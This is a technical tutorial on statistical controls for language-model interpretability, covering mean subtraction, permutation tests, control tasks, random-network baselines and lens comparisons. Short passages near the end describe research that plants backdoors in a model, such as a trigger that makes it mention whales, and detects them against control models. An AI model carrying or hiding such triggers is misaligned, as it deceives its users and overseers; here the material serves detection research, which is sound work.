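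A random-pair baseline avoids the forced negative values altogether. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. Its correction rescales a cosine c using the average μ for unrelated pairs,

(c − μ) / (1 − μ),

so 0.95 becomes 0.5 when μ is 0.90. This makes models with different backgrounds easier to compare. Unlike mean subtraction, it can't change which pairs within a model are most similar, so it doesn't help when a dominant coordinate distorts the ranking.

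### Choosing the reference mean

The reference texts should resemble the texts under study in everything but the feature of interest. Tuomi measured mean activations in Phi-2 after the model's normalization step. Means from two sets of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98, but means from prose and code had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84. If two means have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.8, subtracting the prose mean from code activations leaves a shared component 63% as long as the original. The mean also varies by layer, with a cosine of 0.24 between the means at layers 6 and 30.

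A researcher can also use a narrower mean, such as one for each prompt template or each class. Suppose an activation has three parts at right angles: 10 units common to all prompts, 4 or −4 depending on the template (a review or a letter), and 1 or −1 depending on the class (positive or negative). With means from a large, balanced reference set, the cosines are:

| Mean | Same class, different template | Same template, different class |
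|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Global | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| Per template | 1 | −1 |
| Per class | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the global mean removes only what all prompts share, so the template still determines most of the similarity. Subtracting a per-template mean removes the template's wording and layout and leaves the class. Merin's minimal-pair probe is an extreme version of this, with a separate mean for each question. Subtracting a per-class mean removes the class and leaves the variation within it. This can test whether two positive reviews resemble each other in anything besides their sentiment, but not whether the model separates positive from negative reviews. The values are exactly 1 and −1 only because nothing else varies in this example.

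A per-template mean works only if each template's reference prompts include equal numbers of both classes. If all the letters are positive and all the reviews negative, the template means and the class means are identical, so subtracting either removes both features.

### The right mean for a difference vector

Subtracting one global mean has no effect on a difference vector, because the mean cancels:

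(a⁺ − m) − (a⁻ − m) = a⁺ − a⁻.

Subtracting the mean from both members of a minimal pair therefore isn't a control. Mu and Viswanath saw a similar but partial effect in word analogies, which compare the difference between two words with the difference between two others. Their correction improved analogies by only 0.4%, and they suggest that subtracting one word vector from another had already cancelled part of the common component. A per-template mean also cancels when both members use the same template. Per-class means don't cancel, but subtracting them removes the mean difference between the classes, which is usually what the researcher wants to study.

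Difference vectors have their own common component, such as the possible signal for ungrammaticality in the pairs that Zhou and colleagues compared. The informative control is to subtract the mean difference of a reference set of pairs,

d̄ − d̄_ref,

where the reference pairs are either control pairs or pairs for many other features. In the earlier example of two unrelated grammatical phenomena, this would reduce the cosine from 0.64 to 0. If some similarity remains, a component common to all errors does not explain it.

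Centring causes the same artefact in activation differences. Centring two phenomena on their own average makes their cosine similarity −1, but with the 67 English phenomena of Zhou and colleagues, centring forces the average similarity to only about −0.015. The reference pairs should cover many features, because the error in their average depends more on the number of features than on the number of pairs. For example, centring a concept's vector on the average of 100 other concepts keeps that error small.

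### When the mean is the finding

Sometimes the component common to all texts is the result of interest. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to play a game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

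The procedure resembles a minimal pair in which the text stays the same and the model changes. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 random texts, unrelated to the finetuning, through both versions of a model. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activation from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ̄_j = average over texts of (h_j^finetuned − h_j^original).

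They read these averages mainly with Patchscope and steering, and call these two methods plus the logit lens the Activation Difference Lens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens, and records which tokens it would output. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering adds the vector to the activations while the model writes, which made its answers resemble the finetuning data. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

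The researchers tested how informative these readings are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to identify the subject of the finetuning. Baseline agents received ordinary answers from the models instead. Both kinds of agent could also send prompts to the original and finetuned models. Another language model, given the right answer, graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject.

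| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Best baseline | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better without prompting the models than the best baseline did with 50 prompts. But even with the activation differences, it usually identified the subject but not the details. The baselines did well on the secret-word models, which openly reveal that they are playing a game.

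Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow data set shares a subject, so a model can reduce its training loss by always representing that subject, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the finetuned activation's component along δ̄ with the original model's component. As a control, they did the same along differences between random activations of the original model, since an arbitrary direction might not affect the output at all. Replacing the component along δ̄ made predictions worse on the finetuning data in all three models tested. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, which is consistent with overfitting. It made them slightly worse in Gemma, but replacing the control directions had a similar effect.

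Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the signal, which also supports this explanation. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the finetuning set reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well when its training data included unrelated text. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the method's success on narrowly finetuned models is weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

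Centring each model's activations on that model's own mean would have hidden this result, because the average difference between the two models' activations, δ̄, would then be exactly zero. A better control would subtract the average δ̄ of other finetuned versions of the same model. For the false-fact models, that would remove what comes from training on synthetic documents in general and leave what comes from each model's particular subject.

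### Subtracting too much

The random texts had nothing to do with baking or finance, yet the finetuned models' average activations on them contained information about those subjects. Neutral reference texts therefore don't guarantee a neutral mean, because a model can add a feature to its activations on every text.

More often, the reference texts contain the feature. If a proportion p of them have a feature that adds a vector c to the activation, the mean includes pc. After subtraction, texts with the feature retain (1 − p)c and texts without it have −pc. For example, if 80% of the reference reviews are positive, positive reviews keep 0.2c and negative ones have −0.8c. Negative reviews will then look much more alike than positive ones, even if the model represents both equally well. If every reference text has the feature, subtraction removes it completely from the texts that share it. The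 difference between texts with and without the feature is still c, so subtraction distorts cosines between single activations but not difference vectors.

Removing dominant directions can have the same effect. Mu and Viswanath point out that another method computed its top direction from the data set under test. For a set of headlines, that direction might encode what news articles have in common, so removing it could remove the topic. Mu and Viswanath computed their directions from the whole vocabulary instead. A feature can also remain after this step. In several models, including Qwen3, Holmström and colleagues found layers where a probe could not identify a text's language from the directions that held 98% of the variance, but identified it correctly 96% to 99% of the time from the remaining directions.

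A researcher can check for over-correction before subtracting the mean. If separate pairs have already given a mean difference d̄ for the feature, the researcher can score the reference activations along d̄ to see whether the feature is common among them. A more direct test is to repeat the analysis with a second reference set that contains few examples of the feature. If a similarity appears only with the second mean, subtracting the first mean probably removed the feature. The two sets should match in everything else, because a difference in topic or style could also explain the result.

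## Shuffling labels and randomising the model

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate two kinds of text at each of 32 layers, tests every probe on the same 100 unseen examples and reports the best accuracy, 62%. At a layer chosen in advance, random guessing would reach 62% only about 1% of the time. If the 32 layers were independent, the best one would reach it 29% of the time. Subtracting the mean from the activations wouldn't expose this problem, because it comes from choosing the best layer. The researcher can estimate what accuracy chance alone would produce by running the same search with labels that carry no information.

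### The permutation test

A permutation test has four steps:

1. Run the analysis on the real labels and record the statistic, which here is the accuracy at the best layer.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, keeping the number in each class the same.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled labels: train all 32 probes again, choose the best layer again and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffles, count the k shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, and compute

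p = (1 + k) / (1 + B).

If 286 of 999 shuffles reach 62%, p is 287/1,000, or 0.29. A researcher who picked the best layer from the real results and then shuffled the labels only at that layer would get about 0.01. Each shuffle also has to repeat any other choice that depends on the scores, such as the token position or the strength of the probe's regularisation.

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, p would be 0 whenever no shuffle matched the real score, and no finite number of shuffles can justify a p of 0. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the formula is valid for any B, but the smallest p it can give is 1/(B + 1). That is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

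A common alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers, it lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0016, and a permutation test needs at least 639 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. It is also stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to succeed or fail together. Taking the best layer within each shuffle accounts for this, as long as each shuffle uses the same labels at every layer.

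The statistic also has to be comparable across layers, as accuracy is. The raw length of a mean difference isn't comparable, because the longest one would nearly always come from a late layer, whether the labels were real or shuffled. Dividing each layer's length by that layer's average length over the shuffles corrects for this.

### Flipping the signs of pairs

For minimal pairs, it is better to swap labels at random within each pair than to shuffle them across all the prompts. Shuffling across prompts gives the two groups different topics, which brings back the topic differences that pairing was meant to remove. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference vector d_i, so the researcher can simply multiply each d_i by 1 or −1 at random. If the edit has no consistent effect, d_i and −d_i are equally likely, and the result from the real labels should be typical of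 the results from random swaps.

The choice of shuffle matters in the earlier algebraic example, where the concept difference is 1.2, the word differences are 3 and the topic part is 10. With 100 pairs, the mean difference has a length of about 1.24. Random sign flips give about 0.32, so the effect is obvious. Shuffling across pairs gives about 1.45, which is longer than the real mean difference, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that there is no effect.

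Pairs from the same template aren't independent, so their signs have to be flipped together. For example, suppose 200 pairs come from eight templates, 25 from each. The edit has no general effect, but within each template it produces the same difference vector of length 1, and the eight vectors point in unrelated directions. The mean difference then has length 1/√8, or 0.35. Flipping all 200 signs separately gives about 0.07, so the real value is five times larger and looks too large to be chance. Flipping all 25 pairs of a template together gives about 0.35, so the real value is not unusual.

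The same applies to a probe's training and test sets. If prompts from one template are in both, the probe can recognise the template instead of the feature. Tokens from the same text also need to be in the same set.

### How many pairs a test needs

Eight pairs have 2⁸, or 256, possible sign patterns, which is few enough to try them all. The full set includes the real pattern, so p is the share of patterns that score at least as high as the real one, and there is no need to add 1.

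The smallest possible p depends on the statistic. The average score along a direction fixed in advance has a sign, so the real pattern can have a higher value than all the others, which gives a p of 1/256, or 0.004. For the length of the mean difference, the smallest p is 2/256, or 0.008, because flipping all eight pairs turns d̄ into −d̄, which is equally long, so every pattern ties with its opposite.

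With five pairs, a test on the length can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the effect. The number of ways to swap the labels depends on the number of independent units, so the 200 pairs from eight templates have only 256 patterns.

### Scoring pairs against their own mean

A mean difference always resembles the vectors that went into it. Take 25 random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Their average d̄ has a length of about 1/√25, or 0.2. Each vector contributes 1/25 of itself to that average, so its dot product with d̄ is about 0.04, and its cosine is

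0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2.

The vectors are pure noise, but their cosine of 0.2 looks like overwhelming evidence of a shared direction because the cosine between two unrelated vectors would typically be within 0.016 of zero.

A careless permutation test makes this worse. If the researcher computes d̄ once from the real signs and flips the signs only when scoring, the real pattern scores higher than any other, because every vector has a positive score against a mean that includes it, so any flip lowers the total. Trying all 2²⁵ patterns would give a p-value of about one in 34 million. Recomputing d̄ after each flip removes the false result, since the flipped data then also give a cosine of about 0.2.

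Even with a correct p, the cosine of 0.2 overstates how well the direction fits. For these random vectors, pairs left out of the mean score about 0. With few pairs, the researcher can leave out one at a time and score it against the mean of the rest. These scores are not independent, because each pair also helps to score the others, so the researcher still has to repeat the whole procedure for each round of flips.

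### What a small p means

Passing a permutation test means that meaningless labels rarely score as high as the real ones, but it doesn't identify the property behind the score. If 100 sentences swap "great" for "superb", every difference vector at the edited word contains the same difference between two word vectors. The sign-flip test will then give the smallest p-value that the number of flips allows, even though the sentiment hasn't changed. Almost any consistent edit will pass, so passing shows only that the activations respond to the edit, and control pairs are needed to test whether they respond to the concept.

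A significant effect can also be tiny. If the difference vectors share a component of length 0.3 and each has its own unrelated part of length 3, the average cosine between two of them is only 0.01. With 100 pairs, the mean difference has a length of about 0.42, compared with 0.30 when the signs are flipped at random. In thousands of dimensions, that 0.30 hardly varies from one flip to the next, so p will be the smallest value the test can give. Adding pairs makes ever smaller effects significant, so a report should give an effect size alongside p.

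### Control tasks

A probe can learn random labels if each word or template keeps the same label throughout. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used such labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise.

They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it at every occurrence. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can score well on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

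selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising which tag usually goes with which word. Shuffling the tags separately for every occurrence wouldn't have revealed this. Neither probe could predict the shuffled tags in new sentences much better than by always choosing the most common one, so both would have passed the test. Label shuffling only tests whether a score could be luck, while a control task tests whether the probe is flexible enough to reach that score by memorising.

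Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Barez and colleagues go too far in interpreting high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The probe that labels reviews by the words "film" and "movie" does not detect sentiment, but it would be highly selective if the control task gave every review's title a random label, because it ignores titles.

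*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that a probe learns a control task without help from the representation. Random labels don't guarantee this. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the activations help because they identify the word, so selectivity depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from them as well as on its capacity to memorise. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on a control task for parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other tests.

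Researchers also use the term "control task" loosely. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, made its "control tasks" by randomly permuting the target values, and averaged the results over ten permutations. This is label shuffling, so the resulting "selectivity" measures improvement over chance and gives no information about memorised words. To interpret a selectivity figure, a reader has to check how the study assigned the random labels.

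*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe distinguishes successes from failures there. Against this second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B (guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). The control probes reused the regularisation strength chosen for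 the real ones.

### Control tasks for interventions

Methods that change a model's behaviour can also be too flexible. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways of finding a direction that controls a model's next word, using 29 tasks built from minimal pairs. After "The author near the senators", for example, the model should continue with "is", and after "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method proposes one direction. As in Merin's tests, the experiment then replaces one prompt's component along that direction with the other's, and measures how far the prediction moves:

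log [ (P(is) / P(are)) × (P′(are) / P′(is)) ].

P is the probability before the replacement and P′ the probability after it. A value of 0 means no effect. If the model makes "is" nine times as likely as "are" before the replacement and one ninth as likely after it, the value is the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4.

One of the methods, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains its direction to produce the desired change in output, while a linear probe and a mean difference use only the activations and their labels. For the control task, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones. In a task where the model should continue with "he" or "she", they changed the targets to "dog" and "give" but kept the prompts in the same two groups. Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

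| Model | Effect: DAS | Effect: probe | Effect: mean difference | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Pythia-70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had the largest raw effect in every model, almost three times the probe's in the largest one. The two were level on selectivity at 70 million parameters, and the probe was more selective in every larger model. Random directions had an effect of at most 0.05, so comparing DAS only with them would have made it look far superior. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's output during training.

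The control is more demanding for DAS than for the probe and the mean difference. DAS trains a new direction for "dog" and "give". The other two methods depend only on how the prompts are grouped, which hasn't changed, so they produce the same direction as before. There is no reason to expect that direction to favour "dog" over "give", so subtracting the control effect lowers their scores only slightly. The probe's selectivity can exceed its raw effect, because Arora and colleagues subtract the control effect before choosing the best token position, and the control effect can be negative. The results show that a large DAS effect is poor evidence of a mechanism the model already had, but not that the directions DAS finds on the real tasks are wrong.

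### Running the analysis on a random network

DAS also found an effect in an untrained Pythia model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for this kind of result, in which the full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper, in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats its film-review demonstration as the easy case, which a correction for multiple comparisons fixes. In the harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

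To detect these, the researcher replaces the model with B randomly initialised copies of the network instead of shuffling the labels B times. The other steps and the formula for p are the same as in the permutation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives of this kind.

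The paper applied the test to BERT with 100 random copies. For sentiment, the paper trained linear probes on 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always choosing the most common tag.

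BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew clearly in the later layers, and a larger sample might make it significant. The number of copies also limits how small p can be. With 100 copies, p can't go below 0.0099, so no layer could pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which requires 0.0042. The study would need at least 239 copies, or a test that uses the best layer from each copy.

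Randomising all the weights is only one option. *Dead Salmons* lists several others, and each allows for a different uninteresting explanation:

| What the researcher randomises | Explanation that a higher real score counts against |
|---|---|
| The labels | Luck in the search or in a small sample |
| All weights, including the word vectors | Any network of this design passes on enough about the words |
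| All weights except the word vectors | The trained word vectors already contain the information |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the model produces the result without that block |
| The coordinates, by a random rotation | The result would be the same along any set of axes |

Another option is a partly trained version of the same model, which tests whether the result depends on what the model learned late in training. The null has to fit the claim. For example, rotating the activations preserves all angles and distances, so it doesn't change a linear probe's accuracy under the usual kinds of regularisation. Rotation is a useful null for claims about single neurons, though, because those claims depend on the model's own coordinates.

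### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and left the model unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with randomised weights.

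They compared the trained model with four alternatives. The first had all its weights randomised, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. The third was the Pythia model before its first training step. The fourth kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time, so the input carried no information about which word it was.

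A language model used example texts to write a description of each of 100 autoencoder features per layer, then used the description to judge whether markers in other texts were around the right tokens. With the noise inputs, its judgements were close to guessing. With the three randomised networks, they were often about as good as with the trained model. The gap between trained and randomised networks narrowed as model size increased from small models such as Pythia-70M. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained from random networks well, but it used single-layer models.

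What did differ was how many kinds of token activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ q_v log₂ q_v, summed over tokens v,

where q_v is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v, in the examples that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised networks, it was mostly lower and didn't rise. Their features tended to respond to one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe and therefore gives them good scores.

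Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the noise inputs also produced high values. A feature that responds to unrelated tokens at random has high entropy without being abstract, so high entropy suggests abstractness only when the feature also has a good description.

### The objection that random networks carry information

A high score on a random network may not be a false positive, because the network receives the same text as the trained model and its random weights mix the word vectors without erasing them. A probe that finds sentiment in a random BERT may be detecting the word "dreadful", which is still present in the activations. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer may likewise be capturing real structure in the text, a possibility Heap and colleagues acknowledge. *Dead Salmons* warns that layers which fail its part-of-speech test still contain part-of-speech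 information, because much of it is already in the word vectors.

A score that an untrained network can match can still show that sentiment is readable from the activations, but researchers usually claim more. "The model represents sentiment" suggests that the model learned something about sentiment, and such a score is no evidence of that. If the claim is only that sentiment is readable, shuffled labels are enough and the random network is the wrong control.

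Equal scores can still hide a difference in what the probes read. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on ELMo with probes on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

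A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate on real tags than one on the untrained network. But it is 10 points worse at memorising random tags, so word identity is harder to read from that layer. To match the untrained network's accuracy on real tags, the probe has to rely more on something else, presumably what the model learned about grammar from context. Hewitt and Liang also cite a study by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained networks nearly matched trained ones until the researchers gave the probes less training data. The trained models then did significantly better, because a small data set leaves a probe fewer words to memorise.

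Minimal pairs raise the same issue. A random transformer would easily pass the sign-flip test on "great" and "terrible", because the same edit changes its activations in a similar way each time. Pairs with new words, such as "superb" and "dreadful", are a harder test. In a network with random word vectors, "superb" is no closer to "great" than to "terrible", so about half the new pairs should score positive. If the trained model scores well above that, it has learned something the words have in common. Testing a network with trained word vectors and random layers shows how much of this was already in the word vectors.

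## Comparing an elaborate lens with a simpler one

The logit lens uses only weights that a model already has, while newer lenses take extra data and computation to build. A newer lens might put "Mars" at the top of its list when a model is working out the colour of a planet. If the logit lens lists "Mars" too, the extra work has added nothing in that case.

### Three lenses

All three lenses below end with the model's own output step, which normalises an activation and then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They differ in what they do to the activation h first. The logit lens does nothing to it:

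softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction at an intermediate layer as at the output. This is roughly true near the end of a model but often false in early layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, cite work by Belrose and colleagues in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

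The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed, adds a matrix A_ℓ and a bias vector b_ℓ for each layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

Training chooses both so that the result matches the model's final next-token probabilities as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from a team at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final activation per unit of a tiny change in coordinate j of h. These sensitivities vary from text to text, so the lens uses their average,

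J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

over many prompts, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses.

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix I, then J_ℓ h = h and the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. The tuned lens also reduces to the logit lens when A_ℓ = I and b_ℓ = 0. The logit lens is the natural baseline for both because any difference between its list and theirs must come from the added matrix or bias.

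### A fair comparison

An elaborate lens should get credit only for what it adds to a simpler one on the same data. The comparison must use the same activations, target words, cut-off and choice of layers for both, because searching more layers gives a lens more chances to find a match by chance. The simpler lens sometimes does much worse, as the logit lens did compared with retrieval on image patches.

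The totals don't show how consistent an advantage is. Suppose the elaborate lens finds the target word in 60 of 100 prompts and the simple one in 50. If they disagree on only ten prompts, the elaborate lens must succeed on all ten, and chance would produce such a one-sided result about 0.2% of the time. If they disagree on 40, the elaborate lens succeeds on 25 and the simple one on 15, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by randomly swapping the two lenses' results within each prompt, as the sign-flip test swaps the members of a minimal pair.

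### Applying a lens to a difference vector

For "The film was great" minus "The film was terrible", a useful readout would have words of praise at the top and words of criticism at the bottom. Normalisation complicates this. It divides an activation by a measure of its length and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) folds the linear parts of this step into the unembedding matrix. If U is the combined matrix, the token scores before the division are

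z(h) = U J_ℓ h,

with J_ℓ = I for the logit lens. These scores subtract cleanly:

z(a⁺) − z(a⁻) = z(a⁺ − a⁻).

Dividing activations by their lengths can make their scores differ even along a direction where the activations are equal. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (3, 0) have lengths 5 and 3, so the division gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The first coordinate was 3 in both activations, but it now appears 0.4 lower in the first one, and so does the score of any token that lies along that axis.

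The tuned lens needs one more adjustment. Its bias is the same for both activations, so it cancels:

(A_ℓ a⁺ + b_ℓ) − (A_ℓ a⁻ + b_ℓ) = A_ℓ (a⁺ − a⁻).

Applying the full tuned lens to the difference adds the bias b_ℓ back. If the difference is small, the list will mostly reflect that bias.

Petrowitsch and colleagues rescale a difference vector d to the length of a typical activation before the output step,

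√D · d / ‖d‖,

where D is the number of coordinates. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so the list is the same as for the linear scores. What disappears is any sign of how large the difference was.

That matters because every non-zero vector has a top token. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and 150,000 tokens, and each token's readout vector has length 1. If the readout vectors point in unrelated directions, the best token for a random difference will score about 4.5 after rescaling. The table compares this with two invented pairs:

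| Source of the difference | Length | Top linear score | Top score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" / "terrible" | 3.2 | 0.32 | 6.4 |
| "great" / "superb" (control pair) | 3.0 | 0.24 | 5.1 |
| Rounding error at a token before the edit | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 4.5 |

The score from rounding error is more than 400 times smaller than the sentiment pair's before rescaling, but 70% as large afterwards. Its list of tokens may seem to have a theme, because related tokens tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. A report should therefore give the length of the difference with each readout, so that readers can recognize rounding error. Length isn't enough to distinguish the control pair from the sentiment pair, because the control pair's difference is almost as long. The report should therefore also include the control pair's readout, which should look different if the sentiment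 pair's list describes sentiment.

With the Jacobian lens, J_ℓ d estimates the average change in the final activation when the activation at layer ℓ changes by d. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. The lens can also miss most of a vector. In the concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues studied, a few token directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the equivalent of a control pair to compare models before and after finetuning. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, such as a trigger that makes the model bring up whales. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. One was a set of refusal words in the readout of a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The other came from a trigger-search method that ranked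 the trigger highly, but did the same in a control model with no backdoor. Comparing each finetuned model only with the original would have missed both errors.

### Unspoken intermediates in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word of the output. The sets covered facts that take several steps, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Every intermediate was a single token. For each prompt, they chose one position and counted the intermediate as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results across many values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the intermediate first.

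The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

On one prompt, where "Mars" is the intermediate and "red" the answer, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars" and then "red" at successively deeper layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but only word fragments in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and other output predictions crowded out "Mars". The researchers chose this and five other prompts to illustrate how each lens fails, so the scores on the six sets are better evidence of how often each one fails.

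Those scores count only successes, so they don't measure how often a lens lists a plausible intermediate that the model isn't computing. As with the words retrieved for image patches, one way to measure this is to look for each prompt's intermediate in the readouts of other prompts from the same set.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lenses' directions affect the output. They first deleted the activation's component along each lens's direction for the intermediate and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. For multi-step facts, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction had about twice the effect of deleting either other lens's. The Jacobian lens should have some advantage on this test because it is built from effects on the output. A direction could affect the output strongly without being the one the model uses for its intermediate step.

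A swap is a more specific test. For two tokens with lens vectors v_s and v_t, it expresses part of the activation as c_s v_s + c_t v_t and exchanges the two coefficients:

h ← h + (c_t − c_s)(v_s − v_t).

The swap succeeds only if the model's top answer changes to the one the new intermediate implies. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' in all three sizes of Claude tested. But in another experiment with Jacobian-lens swaps, exchanging numbers in questions about number relations never changed the answer as intended, while exchanging countries did in 42 of 48 trials. When a swap failed, doubling its strength often produced the intended answer.

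### A good predictor that ignores the input

The ranking reverses when the test is next-token prediction. The tuned lens agreed best with the model's actual output at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the network. Choosing a lens by this measure would select the one that recovers the fewest intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's low score desirable, since they want to find what the model is computing on the way to its output.

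In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's lead came from its bias b_ℓ, a vector it adds to every activation. The logit and tuned lenses had very similar token vectors there, with an average cosine of about 0.9, yet they gave different probabilities. Removing the bias almost eliminated the difference, so the matrix A_ℓ was close to the identity. Because b_ℓ doesn't depend on the text, this advantage is no evidence that early activations contain the answer.

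This is similar to always choosing the most common digit in Merin's probing experiment. The same check works for any lens. Giving it the average activation every time shows how much of its score doesn't depend on the text.

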